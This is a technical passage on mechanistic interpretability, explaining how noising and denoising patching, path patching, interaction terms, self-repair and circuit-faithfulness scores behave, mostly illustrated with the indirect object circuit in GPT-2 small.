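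Khemais links the theorem to recoveries above 1 and reports one from a small trained transformer, at a site where ablation left most answers correct. The example itself doesn't produce such a recovery, because each patch recovers only half of the gap. In an additive model, a recovery above 1 requires something else in the model to shift the output in the opposite direction.

### Path patching and edge patching

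All of these scores depend on what counts as the pathway. When researchers patch a head, every later component that reads from it receives the new value. They can't tell from the result whether the head acts on the output through a second head, or acts directly while the second head only amplifies or dampens the signal. Path patching separates these cases by changing the value for only some of the later components.

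Wang and colleagues introduced the method in their study of the indirect object task. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its output with its value from a three-name prompt, but only along routes that pass through the residual stream and the MLPs and avoid all other heads. Patching three late heads, including head 9 in layer 9, caused a large drop in the logit difference. Patching two others raised it, because those heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. They then traced the circuit backward by patching only the routes from earlier heads into the three heads whose patching had lowered the logit difference.

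Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and a residual stream that bypasses both. Its output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path, so they give each appearance its own label:

output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

Researchers can then set each copy of the input to its clean or corrupted value. The path through both layers, for example, uses only the copy x3. Giving each path its own copy of the input is equivalent to copying each layer once for every component that reads from it. A recanting witness can therefore take both its clean and corrupted values in the same run. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is exactly the deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

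Suppose f0 doubles its input, f1 passes on only the amount above 2, and x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the corrupted output is 0. Corrupting f0 as a whole lowers the output to 1, a loss of 75%. Corrupting only its route through f1 lowers the output to 3, a loss of 25%. Corrupting only its direct route lowers the output to 2, a loss of 50%.

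Path patching blocks the other routes but doesn't remove interaction. Restoring only the path through both layers in the corrupted run gives f1(2 + 0) = 0, a recovery of 0%, although corrupting the same path in the clean run loses 25%. The clean contribution of f0 doesn't exceed f1's threshold unless the bypass is also clean. Path-specific effects therefore also have denoising and noising versions.

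Edge patching is a compromise between patching a head and patching a full path. It changes what one component receives from another without changing what the sender passes to other components. But the sender's value still depends on all of its inputs, and the receiver's response still reaches every component that reads from it. If a circuit contains two edges into a component and two edges out of it, all four paths through the component stay open. Patching full paths can exclude any of the four, but there are too many paths to test individually. Each residual layer doubles the number of paths, so GPT-2 small has almost 17 million at a single position, even if each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs counts as one unit.

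Blocking more routes can change a conclusion. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name has appeared before. In the standard account, an earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses these records to find what to copy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by feeding the real text only into the routes in the account and random text into the others. The account explained 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error, where 0% meant random text on every route through those heads. Revising the routes, mainly by adding ones through first-layer heads that read the token at their own position, raised the share explained to 49%.

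## Interaction measured in single components

Researchers who patch in only one direction can miss whole parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C, which alone connects to the output. What patching finds depends on how C combines its inputs:

| | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| **C needs both A and B (AND)** | A, B and C | C only |
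| **C needs either A or B (OR)** | C only | A, B and C |

The reasons are the same as for the AND and OR models in the section on interaction. Restoring one input isn't enough to restore an AND's output, and corrupting one input doesn't change an OR's output. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND circuits can arise where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR circuits where heads do the same thing.

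The model that chooses between sooner and later rewards seems to contain AND interactions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the attention outputs of layers 21 and 24 scored much higher under noising than under denoising across 71 pairs of prompts.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this pattern into a method. They search for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and label each connection by which search finds it. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, and those found only by denoising belong to OR gates. If both searches find a connection, its contribution adds to the others. The two circuits must have about the same number of connections. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would include additive connections that the denoising circuit left out,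 and the method would mislabel them as AND.

Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and additive labels in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task by removing one or two connections of the same type into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little. For additive connections, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels also fit what researchers already knew about the heads. AND gates typically combined heads with different roles, while OR gates almost always combined heads with the same role.

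Searching in both directions produced more complete circuits. Removing one hurt the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. Repeated searches also agreed more closely. With one search algorithm and circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs from different random starting points differed in about 90 fewer connections. But the new circuits were no better at reproducing the model's behavior by themselves, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

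The number of gates of each type also depended on the algorithm. One produced roughly equal numbers of all three, and another produced far more additive connections, so these counts are weak evidence about the model itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) have since used gate labels to track how circuits change as Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B are fine-tuned.

### What limits the interaction

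Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure how strongly each component interacts with the rest of the model, which a label doesn't show. Their measure, INT, is the noising effect (TIE) minus the denoising effect (PIE). They also prove a limit on how large INT can be.

The proof looks at the residual stream at the point where the component adds its output. Let z be the stream there in the corrupted run. Switching the component to its clean output adds a vector Δp to the stream, and switching everything that bypasses the component adds another vector, Δr. If F is the function that turns the stream at this point into the outcome score, the four runs are:

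Y00 = F(z), Y01 = F(z + Δp), Y10 = F(z + Δr), Y11 = F(z + Δp + Δr)

The four inputs to F are the corners of a parallelogram with sides Δp and Δr. If F is smooth, as it is for GPT-2, then:

INT = Δpᵀ H Δr

|INT| ≤ ‖Δp‖ × ‖Δr‖ × K

H is the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The second derivatives measure how the slope of F in one direction changes as the stream moves in another. K is the strongest curvature of F in the parallelogram, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The interaction can therefore be large only if the change of prompt moves the component far or moves the bypass far, or if the later layers are strongly curved somewhere in the parallelogram.

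Suppose that, in the earlier example of the invented attention head, the stream consists of two numbers, u and v, and the score is u × v − 0.5. The head raises u from 1 to 3, and the rest of the model raises v from 0.5 to 3.5. The four scores are 0, 1, 3 and 10, as before. The head's change has length 2, the bypass's change has length 3 and the curvature is 1, so INT is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6.

With a more similar comparison prompt, the head might raise u only from 1 to 2. The scores would then be 0, 0.5, 3 and 6.5, and INT would fall to 3. If the score were a weighted sum of u and v instead of a product, INT would be zero however much the prompts differed, because the effect of u would no longer depend on v.

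The bound gives only the maximum interaction, and two very different prompts may still produce none, for example because later layers process the two changes separately. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction for six heads from the indirect object task as they gradually moved each head's patched output from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

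### When the two rankings agree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the order of attention heads by PIE with their order by TIE. They covered five combinations of task and comparison prompt in GPT-2 small, and added larger GPT-2 models and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They patched every head exactly instead of using gradient approximations. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

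| Task | Change in the comparison prompt | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject-verb agreement** | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| **Indirect object** | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| **Gender bias** | One word changes | 0.603 |
| **Greater-than** | The first year now ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| **Indirect object** | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

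In the greater-than task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Agreement was even lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for the indirect object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that the rankings agree when the two prompts are similar. The greater-than task fits this explanation less well than the others. Its prompts differ only in the last two digits of one year, as small an edit as the one for subject-verb agreement, but its correlation is about half as high. The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to how well the rankings agree. The bound depends on how far the model's internal values move and on the curvature of the later layers, and researchers can't determine either from the text.

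A low correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement, because it gives all 144 heads equal weight. Most of them have almost no effect on the task, so their order is partly noise. The results for individual heads show the disagreement more clearly.

### Name movers, detectors and negative heads

For the indirect object task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three names in each corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues had already worked out what 26 of these heads do. In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", nine heads, including induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. Four inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer attention away from "John". Three name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Eight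 backup name movers take over when the name movers fail, and two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

These are the average results for seven of the heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L9H9** | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| **L9H6** | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
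| **L10H10** | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| **L5H5** | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| **L4H11** | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| **L8H6** | Inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| **L10H7** | Negative | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the highest PIE of any head, but the interaction cancels most of that effect in a clean run. If the total effect is about 3.6 points, close to the model's mean score on this task, L9H9 accounts for roughly 70% of the behavior when measured by denoising and 8% when measured by noising.

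The two patching directions give L9H6 effects of opposite sign. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run raises the score by 1.085 points, but corrupting its output in a clean run also raises it, by 0.473 points. A researcher who used only noising would rank this name mover 142nd out of 144, next to the heads that work against the right answer.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the term "backup compensation" for this pattern of a negative INT and a TIE below the PIE. All three name movers and five of the eight backup heads show it. Ranking by TIE places such heads too low. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by TIE.

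The detection heads show the opposite pattern, which the paper calls context-specific. Their PIE is close to zero and almost all of their TIE is interaction. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by TIE, but only L5H5 (19th) ranks that high by PIE. The inhibition heads are similar, though three of them also have a modest PIE.

The prompts help explain why restoring a detection head has so little effect. The head's clean output indicates that a name occurs twice, which helps later heads select between the names in the prompt. The three-name prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so selecting a different name from it has little effect on a score that compares those two. The clean output of a name mover, by contrast, carries the name "Mary".

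The third pattern, a negative PIE with a positive INT, appears in the two negative name movers, which both rankings put at the bottom. The paper describes these heads as harmful, but that holds only for this task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that one of the two, L10H7, improves the model's predictions overall on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's logit, which prevents needless repetition. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output.

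Subtracting the interaction would therefore bring back the name movers but lose the heads that determine which name they copy, so it wouldn't fix the ranking. These figures are also averages over many prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its mean.

### Self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that knocking out all three name mover heads at once reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy.

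McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. For 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

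When McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer, later layers compensated. Another attention layer further on increased its contribution, and late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. When the disabled layer was a middle one, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

A component's noising score is smaller when later layers compensate for its corruption. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 point to the right answer. Corrupting it removes that point, later layers restore 0.7 points, and the researcher records an effect of 0.3. This correctly measures what the model loses, but understates what the layer contributed in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, so the underestimate may be largest for the most important components.

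In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual heads for self-repair, using ordinary text and models from several families. Many heads in later layers showed it, but its strength varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. This variation rules out a simple correction, such as multiplying every noising score by the same factor.

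Some self-repair comes from layer normalization rather than from other components taking over. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model normalizes it by dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. In one 160-million-parameter model, they found self-repair even for heads in the last layer, where no later component could have compensated.

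McDougall and colleagues knocked out the three name movers in the indirect object task and measured how much each later head changed its contribution. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the repair. When the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop lowering its logit. The backup heads instead normally attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying, and more once the copying stops.

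Copy suppression may also help explain why L9H9 looks so strong under denoising. The negative heads suppress a predicted name by attending to an earlier occurrence of it. In a clean run, they can attend to "Mary" in the prompt and cancel part of L9H9's contribution. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so less of that contribution should be cancelled.

Later layers can counteract earlier ones without any interaction, though. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream during ordinary, unpatched runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The correction was roughly proportional to the size of the previous layer's contribution. If a layer always reversed 20% of the previous contribution,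 it would reduce the PIE and the TIE by the same proportion and leave INT at zero. Interaction arises only if the correction depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Patrawala and colleagues did not find layers correcting the previous layer in GPT-2, the model behind most of the evidence on interaction, so newer models may respond to patching differently.

### Where the interaction disappears

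The interaction can be small. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, Vig and colleagues found in 2020 that the PIE and TIE of attention heads were almost equal when the two prompts differed only in a pronoun, such as "she" versus "he". The bound implies this result if the swap barely changes the model's internal values. The newer study's correlation of 0.603 for gender bias is lower than this result would suggest, but the two findings may still be compatible, because small differences can reorder heads whose effects are all close to zero.

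The interaction is also absent from most of the artificial models that researchers use to test their methods. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested 129 Tracr programs and found no interaction in 99 of them for any component or pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

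The Tracr compiler stores each variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can therefore arise only if some operation combines the patched variable with another one that also differs between the two inputs, for example by comparing two counts. Trained models don't have this separation built in.

When INT is zero, noising and denoising give every component the same score, so a benchmark of such programs can't show which direction is better or whether a method overlooks backup heads. *InterpBench* (2024), whose code repository contains the 129 programs, presents its own 86 small transformers as a worst-case test, on the grounds that methods that fail on them won't work on the most advanced models. The compiled programs are closer to a best case for interaction. The 86 transformers may contain more interaction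 than the programs they imitate, because they learn their circuits through training. A more demanding benchmark would include circuits with deliberate backups and components that work only in combination.

Choosing prompts that remove the interaction isn't a general solution either. When the two names in the indirect object task are swapped, PIE and TIE give nearly the same ranking. But none of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 by either measure, including L5H5, which ranks second by TIE with three-name prompts.

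### One well-studied circuit

The evidence linking the sign of INT to a head's role comes mainly from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could check their three patterns only because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles, partly by knocking out whole groups of them. The heads in this circuit also fall into unusually distinct groups. If many components shared the work more diffusely, each INT would be a hard-to-interpret mixture.

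Even in this circuit, the sign of a head's INT isn't enough to identify what the head does. A negative INT doesn't reliably indicate that a head duplicates the work of the name movers. A head that did so should matter more once the name movers are corrupted, but corrupting them barely changed the TIE of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them. The TIE of the fourth, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, even though its INT is only −0.07. A positive INT is also ambiguous, since detection heads and negative name movers both have one.

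For most other tasks, researchers have no independent account of what the components do. In the model that chooses between sooner and later rewards, the high noising scores of layers 21 and 24 show that these layers matter more when the rest of the model is clean. Finding out which other components they depend on would take further experiments.

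## Why the shares of several components do not add up

In GPT-2 small, corrupting the inhibition head L8H6 in a clean run removes 33% of the total effect on the indirect object task, and corrupting the induction head L5H5 removes 29%. Corrupting both at once removes 49%, which is less than the 62% obtained by adding their separate shares.

The shares overlap because L8H6 relies on L5H5 to detect the repeated name. Corrupting L5H5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08 points when L8H6 is intact, but by only 0.58 points when L8H6 is already corrupted, because the model was then making less use of L5H5's output.

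### A term for every combination

Let L(S) be the number of points a clean run loses when researchers corrupt a set S of components. For a single component, L is the TIE. For two components:

L(A, B) = L(A) + L(B) + X(A, B)

X is the cross term, the part of the joint loss that the two single losses leave out. For L8H6 and L5H5, the equation is 1.79 = 1.21 + 1.08 − 0.50. Three components have a cross term for each pair and another for all three together:

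L(A, B, C) = L(A) + L(B) + L(C) + X(A, B) + X(A, C) + X(B, C) + X(A, B, C)

X(A, B, C) = L(A, B, C) − L(A, B) − L(A, C) − L(B, C) + L(A) + L(B) + L(C)

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the loss from corrupting any set of components equals the sum of the losses from corrupting each one alone, plus one cross term for every subset of two or more of them. Like the two-way splits of the total effect, this identity holds for any numbers, so the size of the cross terms has to be measured.

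Three invented models with a total effect of 9 points illustrate the range. In each one, three heads carry the whole behavior:

| | Loss from one head | Loss from two | Loss from three | Sum of single losses | Sum of pair terms | Three-way term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The heads add up** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All three are needed** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | −27 | 9 |
| **Any one is enough** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

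Suppose a model has three heads that can contribute to a behavior, and each head's share is the fraction of the behavior lost when that head alone is disabled. If all three heads are needed, each has a share of 100% and the shares add up to 300%. If any one is enough, each has a share of 0%. Disabling the heads in pairs wouldn't reveal their role in this second case either, because one working head would remain.

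A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross terms, so two components have one and three have four. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have 67,108,837 cross terms, including 325 pairs and 2,600 triples. All 144 heads of the model have about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many for anyone to measure.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both negative and positive cross terms among the pairs they measured. All 36 pairs of an inhibition head and a detection head have negative cross terms, as expected if one head uses the other's output. Hanna and colleagues had described the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small as mostly a chain in the greater-than task, which would also make the cross terms negative. Four of the six pairs fit this description. The other two have positive cross terms and both involve MLP2, the third MLP, which seems to do some of the same work as its neighbors. For example, replacing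 MLP1 with its average output causes a drop of 0.374 points and replacing MLP2 causes a drop of 0.517, but replacing both causes a drop of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum.

A positive cross term doesn't always mean that two components share work. Corrupting the negative name mover L10H7 normally raises the score by 1.25 points, but by only 0.62 once L8H6 is corrupted. This pair has a positive cross term because how much L10H7 lowers the score depends partly on L8H6.

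### Knocking out the whole circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the loss from corrupting each of the 26 circuit heads alone, and these losses add up to 5.66 points. Corrupting all 26 together causes a loss of 4.75 points, so the 67 million cross terms sum to −0.91 points.

The PIEs of the same heads add up to 3.51 points, or 95% of the total effect. This sum is close to 100% by accident, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The name movers and their backups contribute 5.55 points, the inhibition heads 0.56 and the negative name movers −2.46. The nine detection heads contribute −0.13, although their single losses add up to 3.42. A sum near 100% is therefore no evidence that the shares describe separate parts of the behavior.

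Treating the circuit as one component and the other 118 heads as a second reduces the number of cross terms to one. These are the changes in the logit difference relative to the clean run:

| | Circuit intact | Circuit corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Other heads intact** | 0 | −4.75 |
| **Other heads corrupted** | −1.44 | −3.68 |

The MLPs keep running in all four cases. But only attention heads move information between positions, and both prompts end in the same word. Corrupting every head therefore produces the same final vector as the corrupted prompt, so 3.68 is the total effect.

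As calculated earlier, the circuit accounts for 129% of the behavior by removal and 61% by isolation, with only the circuit left intact. The same calculation for the other heads gives 1.44 / 3.68 = 39% by removal and (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68 = −29% by isolation:

| | Circuit | Other heads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By removal** | 129% | 39% | 168% |
| **By isolation** | 61% | −29% | 32% |

The shares add up to 100% only if you pair one group's removal share with the other group's isolation share, as in 129% − 29% or 61% + 39%.

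The share is negative because the other heads push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, corrupting every head did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone, so the negative share is not just a product of averaging.

Readers who compare these figures with the interaction (INT) need to watch the sign. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a cross-interaction of −2.52 between the circuit and the other heads, whereas INT as defined here is +2.5:

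INT = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 0 + 4.75 + 1.44 − 3.68 = 2.51

The small difference is due to rounding. The signs differ because the cross term is added to a loss and INT is added to a score. If two groups depend on each other, their cross term is negative and their INT is positive.

### Reporting what is left over

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when an exposure acts through several mediators. If one mediator affects another, it can become a "recanting witness", and trials can't determine the natural indirect effect through each mediator. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) extended the approach that assigns people a randomly drawn mediator value. This splits the total effect into a direct effect, an indirect effect through each mediator, and an explicit remainder. Researchers don't need to know which mediators affect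 which others to use it.

The remainder exists because researchers draw each mediator independently of the others, as *Nonparametric inference for interventional effects with multiple mediators* (2020) points out. Suppose a disease develops only in people who have both high blood pressure and inflammation. Among unexposed people, half have each condition and the two are unrelated, so 25% have both. The exposure doesn't make either condition more common, but it makes them occur in the same people, so 50% have both. The indirect effect through each condition is zero, and the whole effect of 25 percentage points is in the remainder.

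A mediator's share can also depend on how researchers number the mediators. Suppose the exposure switches on two mediators, and the outcome rises by 10 points only if both are on. Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues (2020) write in *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* that the 2017 definitions measure each mediator's effect with lower-numbered mediators at their exposed values and higher-numbered ones at their unexposed values. Mediator 1 then gets 0 points and mediator 2 gets 10, and swapping the numbers swaps the effects. Loh and colleagues instead keep all the other mediators at their unexposed values. Each mediator then gets 0 points however they are numbered, and the 10 points go into the remainder.

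*Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes* (Davies, De Stavola and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report such a result. It used Danish records on 207,659 women giving birth for the first time. Women who grew up with material deprivation in their early years had a risk of gestational diabetes 0.43 percentage points higher than women who had little adversity in childhood. The indirect effect through body mass index was 0.12 points, the one through depression was 0.00, and the direct effect was 0.31. The paper also reports the remainder, which was 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02), so readers can see that the parts add up in this case.

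A single remainder lumps several interactions together. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* separates them and divides the total effect into ten components for just two mediators, or nine if one mediator affects the other.

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies interventional effects to neural networks that steer a simulated aircraft, drive a car in a racing game or identify birds. All information in these networks passes through concepts that people can name, such as "climb" or "dive". The theory includes a remainder for interaction among concepts. In the aircraft and racing tasks, the researchers also trained the networks to make the concepts' contributions add up, which people studying an existing model cannot do.

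On the aircraft task, 94.5% of the measured effect passed through the concepts that applied to the situation, compared with 50.0% in an earlier design. Rountree and colleagues calculate each concept's effect as a Shapley value, which spreads the interaction over the concepts. They then divide the size of each effect by the sum of all the sizes, so the shares always add up to 100%. Two concepts that pushed the aircraft equally hard in opposite directions would each get 50%, although their combined effect would be zero.

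Researchers who have already patched each of a language model's heads separately can report the remainder with little extra work. They only need to patch all of those heads together and subtract the sum of the single effects from the joint effect. They don't need to measure the individual cross terms. In the indirect object circuit, the remainder is −0.91 points.

### Keeping backups from stepping in

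Another response is to change the experiment so that other components can't compensate. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) takes this idea from the study of actual causality, which asks what caused a particular event. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

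The fact held fixed is called a witness. In a language model, the witnesses are components downstream of the ones under test. The researchers corrupt the chosen components in a clean run, but pin the witnesses to the values they had in the original clean run:

loss with witnesses = Y11 − (score with the chosen components corrupted and the witnesses pinned)

In the indirect object circuit, pinning witnesses reverses the ranking of the primary and backup name movers. Without witnesses, the primary name movers have an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With witnesses, the primary name movers have an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The ranking with witnesses matches the usual description of the circuit, in which the primary heads normally do the copying.

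The higher score, however, measures the name movers' effect with the backups pinned. In an ordinary run the backups would respond, so the model wouldn't lose 1.16 points if the name movers failed. Pinning can also block routes that belong to the behavior. L5H5 influences the answer partly through L8H6, so a researcher who pinned L8H6 would miss that part of L5H5's effect.

Researchers seldom know in advance which components to pin, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average the loss over many random choices of which components to corrupt and which to pin as witnesses. Corrupting random sets helps even without pinning, because a component and its backup will sometimes be corrupted together.

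Sampling enough sets takes too long in a large model, so the paper's method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets to try. It gives every head a score that determines how likely the head is to be included, draws sets according to these scores, measures the loss from corrupting each set and raises the scores of heads in sets where that loss is large. The sets shrink during training, with default sizes of 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small. The final scores rank all the heads, so researchers can take the top-ranked heads as a circuit of any size.

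### Damage to the task and damage to everything else

A circuit's faithfulness shows how much of the behavior the circuit can support, but not whether the model needs it. *Slaying the Hydra* adds a removal score called kill:

kill = (clean score − score with the circuit corrupted) / (clean score − score with all candidates corrupted)

This is the noising loss when the baseline is a run with every candidate component corrupted. For the 26-head circuit above, it would be 129%.

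A high kill score may only mean that the circuit contains parts the model needs for everything. The paper's specificity score, net, therefore subtracts the damage that corrupting the same components does to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over the other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill score of 0.9 on its own task and scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 on four others. The negative score counts as zero, so the average damage is 0.2 and net is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Without that rule, better performance on one task could hide damage to another. A kill score above 1 counts as 1.

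The two scores can differ sharply. The paper ranked the heads of Qwen3-1.7B with EAP-IG, the gradient approximation described earlier, on five tasks, including addition and subject-verb agreement. EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the tasks, but its net score was negative for three, meaning that ablating its circuits damaged other tasks more than their own. Many of the same heads ranked at the top for every task.

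Pinning every eligible witness lowered faithfulness, kill and net in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it lowered faithfulness and kill but improved net, though by less than the uncertainty in the estimate. However, the best net score on each of Qwen's five tasks came from a configuration with pinned witnesses. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues suggest this might be because Qwen has many backup heads that serve several tasks, but they did not test this explanation. Their default settings pin no witnesses in any of the three models.

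Corrupting sets of heads worked more consistently than pinning. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better circuits in all three models than training on single heads throughout. But the default version of JuntaLearner barely improved on the simplest alternative, which is to corrupt one head at a time and rank the heads by how much the score falls:

| | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
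| **JuntaLearner, default settings** | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| **JuntaLearner, tuned for each task** | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| **One head at a time** | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

These figures are averages over 15 combinations of model and task. Even when cross terms prevent single-head shares from adding up, the shares can still rank the heads well enough to find a circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the practical advantage of the new method was speed. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for testing each head. In the two smaller models, it was slower than single-head testing.

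### One number for every circuit size

Faithfulness usually changes as a circuit grows, so researchers plot it against circuit size and summarize the curve. MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses two such summaries in its circuit-finding track. That track covers twelve combinations of four models and six tasks, and its circuits can include attention heads, MLPs and the input embedding.

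- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's level. Lower is better.

Both measures give equal weight to equal steps in circuit size, so the step from 1% to 2% of the components counts as much as the step from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behavior. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes the circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages the curve on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. CRS also caps values at 1.

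The choice of summary can reverse a verdict. The paper compares two rankings for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovers the behavior from the smallest circuits onward. The other recovers nothing until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, and then overshoots the full model:

| Summary | Early ranking | Late ranking | Effect of overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CPR** | 0.94 | 1.01 | Raises the score |
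| **1 − CMD** | 0.94 | 0.95 | Lowers the score |
| **CRS** | 0.76 | 0.59 | None |

The late ranking does better on CPR and narrowly better on CMD, while the early ranking does clearly better on CRS. All three summaries also obscure overshoot, where faithfulness exceeds 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 at every size would have a CPR of 1.3, which looks better than a perfect match. Its CMD would be 0.3, the same as for a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.7 at every size. Its CRS would be 1, the same as for a circuit that reproduced the model exactly.

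This affects comparisons between published methods. On MIB, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner's, mostly because they overshot. They also had a higher CRS for faithfulness. But their 1 − CMD scores summed to only 1.0 over the twelve combinations, compared with 9.1 for JuntaLearner.

Some researchers avoid areas altogether and report the smallest circuit that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, did both for two versions of GPT-2 small. One had ordinary further training, and the other was trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. Both solved over 99% of indirect object prompts. The area under the faithfulness curve was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, which suggests that the standard model's behavior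 is easier to isolate. The number of connections needed gives a less simple picture:

| Faithfulness required | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
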